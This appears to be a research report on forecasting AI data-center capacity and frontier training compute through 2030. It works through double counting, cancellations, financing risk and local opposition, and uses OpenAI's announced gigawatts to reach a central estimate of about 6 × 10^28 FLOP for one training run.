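Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus and Anthropic uses it, so a list that includes both the campus and Anthropic's cloud contract with Amazon may count the same capacity twice. Epoch AI expects the finished campus to have 1.925 gigawatts of IT power, and the contract is for up to 5 gigawatts. Together they total up to 5 gigawatts if the contract includes New Carlisle, or up to 6.9 if it covers only new capacity. The campus is also part of the local utility's demand forecast, where it could be counted a third time.

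A forecaster should enter each campus only once. The entries can be listed by owner, ignoring users, when estimating a world total, but who uses a campus matters more than who owns it when estimating the largest training run.

A sum of announced gigawatts can be wrong if it mixes IT power with other measures. At PORTS-Pike, for example, SB Energy (2026) plans to build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation, which it expects to support 8 gigawatts of IT power. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) uses the generation figure in its headline. Reports of the first phase also differ. SB Energy's statement gives 4.25 gigawatts, while Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives 5, probably because the larger figure includes cooling and other overheads.

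The Ohio site and the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, together have 9.4 gigawatts of IT power and need about 12 gigawatts in total to run it. Adding Ohio's headline 10 gigawatts to the 1.4 that the developer gives for Shackelford County produces 11.4, which matches neither figure because the 10 is total power and the 1.4 is IT power. A forecaster who mistook the 10, 8 and 4.25 gigawatt figures for three separate projects would credit Ohio with over 22 gigawatts.

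### One project, several utilities

Developers can also cause double counting before they build anything. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Reuters analysis of requests to connect to the grid. Requests in Texas grew from 48 gigawatts in 2023 to 474 in 2026. Across the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, they exceeded 700 gigawatts, over ten times what US data centers now use.

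Requesting a grid connection costs little, and developers who file first may be connected first. A developer that wants one campus therefore has good reason to apply at several locations and decide later where to build. Each utility records a separate project, and a national total includes all of them.

The number of duplicate requests is unknown, but the experience of the utility company Exelon gives a clue. After Exelon required developers to put up more collateral (money or guarantees held as security), its pipeline of high-probability projects fell by 40 percent. If every project that dropped out was a duplicate, there were about three real campuses for every five requests.

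That is probably too high for duplicates alone, since some developers may have dropped a genuine project because they couldn't afford the collateral. But Exelon had already rated these projects as likely, so a raw list like the one in Texas should contain a larger share of duplicate or speculative requests for projects that will never be built.

Texas's new rules are also weaker than first planned. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee in September and extended projects' deadlines for drawing power. Keeping a spare request will therefore cost developers less than under the original proposal.

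Duplicate requests inflate forecasts of national electricity demand much more than forecasts of the largest training run, because the latter rely on a few named campuses where construction is visible.

### How to count each site once

The safest approach is to count one kind of announcement and match the others to it. Physical sites work best because outsiders can check them. Chip deals are a poor basis for the count even when the companies honor them. Nvidia expects customers to refill the Ohio buildings with each new generation of chips, so over twenty years it could sell 4.25 gigawatts' worth of chips several times for the same power supply.

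The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one unit and one date, such as IT power at the end of 2030, and convert every figure to it.
2. List each physical site once, with its owner, its user and the date of each phase.
3. Match every programme total, cloud contract and chip deal to sites on the list. A matched deal adds no gigawatts, though it may reveal who will use the site or which chips it will hold.
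4. Put whatever doesn't match on a separate line and discount it heavily.

For OpenAI, steps two and three give about 12 gigawatts by the end of 2030, plus TensorWave's 457 megawatts, which have an operator and delivery dates but no published address. Up to 15.5 gigawatts of AMD and Broadcom chips remain for step four. EPRI's medium scenario counts 10 percent of the capacity that is in early planning, and applying that share to these chips adds about 1.6 gigawatts. The total is about 14 gigawatts, before any discount for delay or cancellation at the named sites.

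The fourth step can itself cause double counting. A forecaster who has already added capacity for unannounced campuses should leave out the unmatched chips, because those chips would go into the same campuses.

### When a chip deal brings a new site

A count based on sites can miss capacity that a chip deal helps to create, such as the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. In April 2026, a forecaster using this procedure would have found about 8 gigawatts of IT power for OpenAI, counting its older capacity and the seven Stargate sites. Nvidia's 10-gigawatt deal would have had about 4 gigawatts left after filling every Stargate site except Abilene. Counted at 10 percent, those would have added only 0.4 gigawatts to the forecast. Four months later, OpenAI had leased PORTS-Pike with Nvidia's support for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

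That first phase raises the count for 2030 by about half, so 10 percent was far too low for Nvidia's chips. But the site is at an early stage, and OpenAI wrote that its development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

A better discount would depend on who is paying for the buildings. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing payments, so its chips are more likely to be housed than those of a supplier that only sells chips. AMD has a smaller stake of this kind through its venture arm, which co-led TensorWave's $350 million funding round in June. OpenAI has also made a binding commitment to buy AMD's first gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies. That gigawatt should be counted at more than 10 percent, but if it goes into a Stargate building, it still adds nothing to the total.

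## How much is cancelled, shrunk or moved?

A list that counts each site once can still overstate future capacity, because companies change their plans. A company can cancel a project, shrink it, replace it with another agreement or let another company take it over, and news reports often call any of these changes a cancellation. Only cancelling or shrinking a project leaves the world with less computing capacity. When another company takes over a site, the total stays the same, but that company decides what to train there.

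A cancelled building doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips in use, because the chip maker can sell them to someone else who has room. But at the moment, buildings seem to be scarcer than chips. In September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could "ship significantly more" than it was forecasting, but he wasn't sure that customers could install the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). As long as buildings are the scarcer of the two, cancelling one probably does reduce capacity.

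### What became of Nvidia's 10 gigawatts?

The biggest change so far is to the letter of intent that OpenAI and Nvidia signed in September 2025, for at least 10 gigawatts of systems and up to $100 billion of investment. The companies had expected to settle the details within weeks, but in December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by February the companies had abandoned the plan and that Nvidia would instead buy $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's next funding round.

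The investment fell by 70 percent, but the planned capacity fell by less. Under the new deal, OpenAI committed to use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 3 for inference and 2 for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises 110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*. By August, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts through 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, so about 10 of the 12 are new.

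Planned capacity may or may not have shrunk, depending on what the letter's 10 gigawatts covered. If they included chips for the Stargate sites, OpenAI now plans roughly what it promised. If they were additional to the nearly 7 gigawatts then planned at those sites, planned new capacity has fallen from about 17 gigawatts to 10, though part of that drop would come from comparing facility power with IT power.

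Kress's comments somewhat support the second reading. She said that Nvidia's forecast of about $500 billion in sales for 2025 and 2026 left out the new agreement, and that OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. But the forecast ended in 2026, when the first of the 10 gigawatts was due, so it doesn't show how the rest would have overlapped with Stargate.

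The replacement capacity also comes later. The first gigawatt of Rubin systems was due under the letter in the second half of 2026. Abilene, the only Stargate site running in April, uses the older Blackwell chips, and the Ohio campus that will supply over a third of Nvidia's 12 gigawatts won't open before 2028. The letter is therefore better classed as replaced with a delay than as cancelled.

The 2 gigawatts for training are also useful to know because chip deals seldom specify how the buyer will use the chips. They make up 40 percent of the commitment, slightly less than the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development in 2025. The terms don't require this capacity to be on one campus, and "training" may include experiments as well as final runs.

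### Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. By April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe, the developer, for the adjacent 900-megawatt site, which matches the size of the expansion OpenAI had planned.

MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision as a sign that companies are abandoning parts of Stargate. That is true for OpenAI, but the world total hasn't fallen, and it would rise by 900 megawatts if OpenAI built the same amount elsewhere. But a forecaster who keeps OpenAI's old 2.1 gigawatts and adds Microsoft's new site counts 900 megawatts twice.

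The change matters more for the largest training run. With the same chips as the present campus, 2.1 gigawatts could have delivered about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 120 days at 40 percent utilization. OpenAI's 1.2 gigawatts can deliver about 8 × 10^27, and Microsoft's part can deliver less. The two companies would have to share their hardware to do the larger run at Abilene.

### A smaller guarantee for the same Ohio campus

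In August 2026 Nvidia reduced its proposed financing guarantee for PORTS-Pike, the Ohio campus that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a cut from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* gives the final figure as $105 billion.

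The campus itself did not shrink. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 20-year lease still covers 8.024 gigawatts. But unless Nvidia uses its option to support more than the first 4.25 gigawatts, lenders for the rest will have to rely on OpenAI's own credit or find another guarantor.

Stopping halfway would also cost SB Energy little locally. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for public comment ahead of a definitive agreement. They allow for up to 17 buildings of about 470 megawatts each, so nine would hold the guaranteed phase. SB Energy would make payments in place of property taxes, totalling $1.5 billion if it built all 17. Only $120 million of that would be due even if no building opened. The rest would come to about $5.4 million a year for 15 years for each building in operation. If SB Energy stopped after nine, it would pay about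 $850 million in total, with no annual payments for the other eight.

A forecaster should therefore give the first 4.25 gigawatts more weight than the remaining 3.75. Much of the remainder would come too late to count in a 2030 forecast even if SB Energy kept to its schedule, which runs through 2032.

### AMD and Broadcom have started shipping

AMD's 6-gigawatt deal with OpenAI is under way. In November 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said OpenAI was among the customers already running their first racks of Helios, AMD's new AI system (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD expects its customers to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, and Su said the company knew which data centers the chips would go to.

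A few racks are far from a gigawatt, though. AMD's data center revenue for the third quarter was $8.5 billion, including ordinary server processors. Anthropic's first large lease of Google's TPU chips required $34.5 billion of debt for a little over 1 gigawatt. At a similar price, all of AMD's data center revenue for the quarter would equal about a quarter of a gigawatt, shared among at least five large customers. AMD hasn't missed its date, because it promised only that the first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2026. But OpenAI will probably get most of that gigawatt in 2027 or later. It will also have to share the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others.

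Broadcom also started shipping its chip for OpenAI, called Jalapeño, in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. It had promised to start in the second half of the year, so it met that target at about the earliest possible date. The size of the deal is less certain. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips to its large customers over two years, but Tan said this didn't mean that they would have deployed "all 30 gigawatts" by then. He said late buildings and a shortage of memory, which Broadcom doesn't supply, could cause delays.

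Tan compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's chips on inference and said it could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. A training forecast shouldn't count Jalapeño's gigawatts in full. They could still support training indirectly, by freeing Nvidia chips for training or by generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

### How binding is each kind of announcement?

The table ranks the announcements from least to most binding. A definitive agreement can still let a company buy less than the full amount, so the second column describes what a company would lose by withdrawing.

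| Kind of announcement | Cost of withdrawing | Example | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent or term sheet | Mainly reputation | Nvidia, 10 GW; Broadcom, 10 GW | Nvidia's replaced within five months; Broadcom shipping |
| Agreement with share warrants | The AMD shares OpenAI has not yet earned | AMD, 6 GW | First racks running |
| Signed lease | Rent, often only once buildings open | PORTS-Pike, 8 GW | Guarantee for 4.25 GW; local terms not final |
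| Lease with construction loans | Rent, plus losses for lenders and guarantors | Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites, 1.43 GW | Loans of $15.2 billion raised |
| Construction under way | Money already spent on the site | Stargate's Shackelford County site, 2 GW | First building being roofed in April 2026 |

OpenAI pays no penalty if it leaves some of AMD's warrants unclaimed, and the warrants would be a weak incentive in a downturn. If enthusiasm for AI fell, AMD's shares would probably fall too, so OpenAI would gain less from completing its purchases when it had the most reason to stop.

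A lease gives the developer a tenant but doesn't guarantee that the building will be built. Lake Mariner is one of five sites that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. Fluidstack starts paying as each building there is delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The project's lenders made it more secure by providing $3.2 billion for construction in advance, and the developer, TeraWulf, committed to fund finishing the buildings. PORTS-Pike has a much bigger lease, but the guarantee takes effect only as buildings enter service.

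Construction is strong evidence that a site will eventually hold chips, but weaker evidence about whose chips it will hold. Once a developer has land, power and a partly finished building, another tenant may be willing to take the site. Epoch AI uses the Abilene expansion to illustrate that plans can change even after work begins.

### What share of projects reach construction?

By June 2026, 526 of the 583 data center projects announced in 2025, or 90 percent, had not reached construction, according to a count by the research firm GlobalData reported in MEED. GlobalData rated the likelihood of going ahead as high for 31 of these projects, medium for 387 and low for 108.

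These ratings don't give a completion rate. Fifty-seven projects were already past the planning stage. If only those and the 31 rated highly likely were built, 15 percent of the 2025 projects would be completed. If all the projects rated medium were built too, the share would be 81 percent. To choose between these figures, a forecaster would need to know what probability GlobalData attaches to "medium".

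Part of the 90 percent also reflects normal lead times. MEED notes that an AI data center typically takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so many projects announced in 2025 would not have started by mid-2026 even without setbacks. Any that break ground by 2028 could still open in time for 2030.

Older projects are a better test. MEED reports that 149 projects announced in 2023 and 387 announced in 2024 had not begun construction. (The count of medium-likelihood projects for 2025 is also 387, which may be a coincidence or an error.) A project that has waited since 2023 may well have been abandoned, but MEED doesn't give the total number of projects announced in either year, so we can't calculate what share had not started.

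Other sources don't give a usable cancellation rate. Sightline Climate's estimate for 2026 combines late projects with cancelled ones. The nine cancellations it had recorded are only about 1 percent of the projects it tracks, which is surely below the true rate. For ordinary projects, the true rate is fairly certain to be well above 1 percent and well below 90 percent, but that range is too wide to help a forecaster much.

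### Do these rates apply to the flagship campuses?

The five new Stargate sites that OpenAI named in September 2025 are a small test. According to Epoch AI, construction had not yet begun at three of them at that point, but all five were under active development by April 2026. Counting projects as GlobalData does, all five had passed a stage that only about 10 percent of all 2025 projects had reached by June.

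The weakest of the five was Lordstown, Ohio. Epoch AI saw some cleared land there but no large data center under construction, and there is now a ban on future data centers. Mark (2026), in *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown’s giant data center dream*, a post on an investment blog, reports that SoftBank has since dropped the project. This needs better confirmation, but losing the site wouldn't change the total much, because Epoch AI had expected at most 0.3 gigawatts there.

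OpenAI's September list came to about 7 gigawatts, including a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene. Microsoft took over that 600 megawatts, so it is a loss for OpenAI but not for the world's total capacity. If Lordstown is gone, the world has lost up to 0.3 gigawatts of the list, or about 4 percent, and OpenAI has lost up to 0.9 gigawatts, or about 13 percent.

The ordinary rates are probably far too pessimistic for flagship campuses, because most projects in GlobalData's count don't have OpenAI as a tenant or Oracle and SoftBank as investors. GlobalData also counts a small project the same as a 2-gigawatt one, so its percentages can't be multiplied by gigawatts.

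The Stargate figures may be too optimistic in turn. They cover about a year, and none of the five sites is complete. A company can also finish the first few buildings and drop the rest. MEED reports that in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028, which leaves more time for plans to change. Stargate has done worse outside the United States, where, according to MEED, its backers halted planned data centers in Britain and Norway.

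For a large US campus already under construction, a cancellation discount of about 5 percent seems reasonable when estimating total capacity, and about 15 percent when estimating a particular company's capacity. Both figures are judgements based on very few sites, and they don't apply to PORTS-Pike or to later campus phases on which work hasn't started.

### Could the money run out?

Later phases depend on whether companies can keep paying for them. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Much of the money will therefore buy nothing before 2030.

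Companies that have signed long leases on this scale can't easily walk away from the sites, so existing projects are less likely to be cancelled. But the lease payments leave less money for new projects. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in.

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its evidence came from the case of Anthropic, which had annualized revenue below $9 billion in November 2025 when it announced plans to spend $50 billion on US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for those plans, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

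The debt has two parts. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the investors, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Other investors lent $15.2 billion to build the five Fluidstack sites, with Google backing part of the rent. In both cases, a supplier that profits from selling more chips backs a customer with less established credit.

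Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only some of the difference, because investors in the unsupported part are also repaid last. Those investors still lent, which suggests that Anthropic could have raised at least some money without help.

In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another set of Broadcom chips for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom again supports a large part of the financing.

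But the method may be hard to extend to the deals of 2025. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, by the end of 2028. If each gigawatt needed roughly the same support as the first, Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of debt, far more than the $350 billion of AI chips it expects to ship in two years. Customers would repay older debt as they go, so Broadcom's exposure at any one time would be lower, but still very large.

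Nvidia may already have reached such a limit in Ohio. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that the risk to Nvidia's balance sheet had been making investors very nervous. If one of the world's richest companies hesitates to guarantee 8 gigawatts for OpenAI, Epoch AI's conclusion is more reliable for the next one or two gigawatts than for the next ten.

In November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also said that share prices still looked high on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

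Epoch AI and the Bank could both be right, since Epoch AI asks whether lenders will fund the next round of building while revenue is growing, and the Bank asks what happens if revenue disappoints. If it does, the supplier guarantees that reassure lenders now would cause losses at Broadcom, Google and Nvidia at the same time. Mark cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled. OpenAI is the tenant for most of the capacity in the 2025 deals, so the shortfall matters, though it isn't a crisis by itself.

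A shortage of money would mostly affect capacity that companies have not yet started building. Lenders have already committed the construction money for Anthropic's five sites. But the lenders financing the TPU systems at those sites release their funds in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so signing a $34.5 billion deal doesn't mean the full amount has been spent. A fall in confidence would affect every lab at once, so cancellations at different campuses would be correlated.

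### Will local opposition stop new campuses?

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

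The next day, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise the company's expectations for its computing capacity in 2027, according to one person familiar with the matter cited by the *Wall Street Journal*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) relays the *Journal*'s report. Candidates who favoured moratoriums or stricter conditions on data centres had won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects. OpenAI announced no cuts, delays or cancellations.

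Two days after those talks, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would go ahead with its expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). OpenAI also promised to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of future campuses it owns, to publish their water and electricity use, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials. Friar's statement doesn't contradict the *Journal*'s report, since a company can keep expanding and still expect less capacity in 2027 than it did before.

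Most of what opens in 2027 should already be under construction, because even xAI needed more than a year to reach a gigawatt at Colossus 2. New restrictions could delay the remaining permits or grid connections for those sites, but they are much more likely to affect campuses due in 2028 or later. One such campus is Project Camellia in Georgia, for which OpenAI plans to contract 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. Its agreement already lets the utility cut the supply by up to 1 gigawatt when demand is high, so a training run there might have to slow down.

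A local ban may not reduce the national total, because the company can build elsewhere, as OpenAI says it will do with the capacity it had planned for the Abilene expansion. Moving takes time, though, and few places have several gigawatts of power available. A ban in Lordstown stops at most 0.3 gigawatts. A statewide moratorium in Texas would be far more serious, since three of the seven Stargate sites are there. Sites with permits and partly finished buildings would probably be affected last, however.

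Unannounced capacity is therefore the most at risk from both money and politics. At the earlier growth rates, sites not yet started could supply more than half of the total in September 2030 if campuses take two years to build. Developers would have to find land, permits and lenders for most of those sites in 2027 and 2028, after the elections and with far more debt outstanding. Forecasters should therefore add capacity for future announcements more cautiously than past growth alone would suggest.

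## What does a 2030 forecast look like after the discounts?

OpenAI is the best worked example because it announced the most capacity in 2025 and outsiders have traced much of it to particular sites. The calculation is an illustration, since several inputs are guesses. A forecaster who disagrees with one can change it and multiply again.

The hardware has to be running by early September 2030 for a 120-day training run to finish by the end of the year. Capacities are IT power unless marked as facility power.

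### From 36 gigawatts to 8

OpenAI's three chip deals and its Stargate programme add up to 36 gigawatts. Counting each known site once leaves 12.4 gigawatts due by the end of 2030, including what OpenAI already had. AMD and Broadcom chips with no known site account for 15.5 of the 36 gigawatts. The forecast includes them later, as part of the capacity OpenAI hasn't yet announced.

The next table gives the chance that each group of sites is ever completed, and then how much of it would be open by September 2030. Each cell lists the low, central and high values.

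| Capacity | IT power (GW) | Chance of completion | Share open by September 2030, if completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene and older capacity, already running | 1.9 | 100% in all cases | 100% in all cases |
| Six other Stargate sites | 5.8 | 70%, 85%, 95% | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| PORTS-Pike, first phase | 4.25 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 0%, 46%, 86% |
| TensorWave | 0.46 | 25%, 50%, 75% | 100% in all cases |

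The 85 percent comes from what happened to OpenAI's Stargate sites in their first year. For PORTS-Pike and TensorWave, the 25 and 75 percent are EPRI's low and medium factors for projects in advanced planning, and 50 percent is their midpoint. EPRI didn't measure its factors, so these are all judgements. Measured completion rates would be better, but the first gigawatt campuses opened too recently to provide them.

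A low value is reasonable for a campus like PORTS-Pike that needs its own power plants. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks such projects by satellite. Its paper *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that only about a fifth of US projects to power data centers with on-site gas plants had started clearing land or building.

The central case assumes that every site opens a year late, which is about how far Hyperion's first phase has already slipped. The low case assumes a two-year delay and the high case assumes none. The known dates for the Stargate sites fall in 2027 and 2028, so those sites could open a year late and still be ready for the run. If they opened two years late, perhaps a quarter of their capacity would miss it.

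PORTS-Pike's schedule leaves much less room for delay. If its first 800 megawatts open at the end of 2028 and the rest of the first phase follows at a steady rate until the end of 2030, about 3.7 gigawatts would be ready in September 2030. A one-year delay would cut that to 2.0 gigawatts, and a two-year delay would cut it to zero.

In the central case, discounting for the risk of cancellation reduces the 12.4 gigawatts to 9.2, and discounting for delay reduces that to 8.0. The discount for delay is smaller because OpenAI's 2025 sites are due well before 2030. A forecast for 2028 would need a much larger discount for delay.

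### Adding what OpenAI hasn't announced

A forecast that stops at 8 gigawatts assumes that OpenAI will add no more sites for almost four years, but Epoch AI reports that large data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's own database probably includes the largest sites only for 2024 to 2028, according to the text reposted in *Largest AI Data Center*.

The count also leaves out some capacity that other companies own. Epoch AI's data list both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta. They also list OpenAI as the user of a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which is projected to have 2 million H100e in January 2028.

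The low, central and high cases add 10, 50 and 120 percent, and all three figures are judgements. The central case adds 4 gigawatts, about as much as the first phase of PORTS-Pike added to OpenAI's count in August 2026, and enough to house about a quarter of the AMD and Broadcom chips that have no site. The high figure is what the earlier growth model gives if capacity doubles every 18 months and a campus takes two years to build.

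OpenAI would then have about 12 gigawatts in the central case, roughly nine times its capacity at the end of 2025. Its capacity would double about every 18 months, much slower growth than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year. A slowdown is certain, because tripling every year until September 2030 would take OpenAI past 200 gigawatts.

### One run's share

In the low case, the run gets 15 percent of OpenAI's chips, which is what it would get if OpenAI used a year's budget for final training runs in 120 days. In the high case, it gets 50 percent, which is all the chips used for research and development. In the central case, it gets 30 percent. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so 30 percent would mean using nearly all the training power on one model.

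Converting power to FLOP requires assumptions about chips and utilization. The central case uses Hyperion's projected 390 watts per H100e and 30 percent utilization of the 8-bit peak. The low case uses 500 watts, to allow for older chips, and 20 percent. The high case uses 280 watts, as in Nvidia's Rubin example, and 40 percent. Over 120 days, each gigawatt then delivers 0.8 × 10^28 FLOP in the low case, 1.6 × 10^28 in the central case and 2.9 × 10^28 in the high case. All three cases use the same run length because a longer run would have to start earlier, with less hardware.

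| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total (GW) | 36 | 36 | 36 | Evidence |
| Known sites, each counted once (GW) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | Mostly evidence |
| After the chance of completion (GW) | 7.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 | Judgement, with one year's record for Stargate |
| After delay (GW) | 5.1 | 8.0 | 10.5 | Judgement, based on delays at five campuses |
| With capacity not yet announced (GW) | 5.6 | 12 | 23 | Judgement |
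| Available to one run (GW) | 0.8 | 3.6 | 12 | Evidence for 2024 and 2025, judgement for 2030 |
| Training run (FLOP) | 7 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^29 | Evidence on chips, judgement on utilization |

In the central case the run gets 3.6 gigawatts, a tenth of what OpenAI announced.

The low and high results are extremes because they require every step to go badly or every step to go well. Suppose each step has a one in ten chance of turning out worse than its low value and a one in ten chance of turning out better than its high value, and that the steps are independent. The middle 80 percent of outcomes would then run from about 2 × 10^28 to 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. The true range is probably wider because the steps share causes. If lenders lost confidence, for example, OpenAI would lose some planned sites, open others late and announce fewer new ones.

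Uncertainty about what share of its chips OpenAI would use for the training run contributes most to the forecast's range. Information on how OpenAI divides its chips would therefore narrow the range more than another year of satellite images.

### Why the largest run needs a different discount

Multiplying each site's capacity by its chance of completion works better for forecasting total capacity than for forecasting the largest training run. The largest run depends on the best site, or on a few sites that a company can link.

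Suppose five campuses each have a 50 percent chance of being ready. On average, half their total capacity will be ready. If the campuses succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 50 percent.

The real figure is somewhere in between, because a local ban or a rejected permit usually stops one campus, but many campuses need the same equipment and lenders. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and found that orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. A data center that runs on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover outages and swings in load, so every such campus makes the turbine shortage worse.

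A simple model can include both the risks that all campuses share and the risks specific to each one. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are good, with enough turbines, memory and money. Each of five campuses independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready in good conditions and a 20 percent chance in bad ones. Each campus still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is ready is 84 percent.

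The size of the largest campus matters too. The next table applies the same odds to five real campuses with these planned sizes in megawatts: Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263), Hyperion (2,064), New Carlisle (1,925), Stargate New Mexico (1,750) and Colossus 2 (1,531). The Hyperion figure is a later Epoch AI estimate, and the others come from Epoch's November ranking.

| How the campuses' chances are linked | At least one ready | Expected size of the largest (MW) | Share of Fairwater's planned size |
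|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 2,045 | 90% |
| Good or bad conditions for all | 84% | 1,775 | 78% |
| All succeed or fail together | 50% | 1,132 | 50% |

The expected total is half the planned total in every row, but the largest site to open is only 10 percent smaller than planned if the campuses succeed or fail independently. The five campuses are similar in size, so if the biggest doesn't open but the next biggest does, the largest site is only slightly smaller.

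The 50 percent odds are too pessimistic for these sites, most of which are well under way. New Carlisle already has about 1,037 megawatts running, so the largest site should not end up smaller than that. Still, when allowing for cancellations, a forecaster should apply a smaller discount to the largest site than to the industry total. A delay that affects every site doesn't justify a smaller discount, because the largest site would be late too.

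A single company has fewer sites to fall back on, but OpenAI has some. If PORTS-Pike opens a year late, it would have about 2 gigawatts in September 2030. If it never opens, the New Mexico campus should have about 1.75 gigawatts. OpenAI could therefore expect roughly 2 gigawatts at one site, enough for about 3 × 10^28 FLOP under the central assumptions. It would probably have to link two or more campuses to reach the central estimate of 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

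The more sites a run uses, the closer its discount gets to the discount for the total. An October 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, spread over thousands of kilometres. If each site had a 50 percent chance of being ready, the developer could expect about 5 gigawatts to be ready. It could start with those sites, but it could replace a late one with another of the same size only if it had planned spare sites.

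### The gap to 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. The central estimate for OpenAI is about 3.5 times smaller, but still well inside the range of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP that the study gave for campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts.

Hyperion gives a simpler comparison, without the discounts. At its projected size at the end of 2029, it could do about 4 × 10^28 8-bit operations in 120 days at 40 percent utilization. A company could therefore reach 2 × 10^29 in one of three ways:

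- It could link about five campuses of Hyperion's size.
- It could train on one such campus for about 18 months. That is more than twice the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the practical limit.
- It could build one site with about 9.6 gigawatts of IT power. That is more than four times the size of Fairwater and larger than PORTS-Pike would be when complete.

Combining a longer run with more sites is more realistic. An 8.6-month run would need just over two campuses like Hyperion, ready by mid-April 2030.

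In 16-bit, Hyperion would do half as many operations, about 2 × 10^28 in 120 days, so a run of 2 × 10^29 would need more than nine such campuses. It would need about twenty if the chips were like Nvidia's Rubin, which loses more than half its speed in 16-bit.

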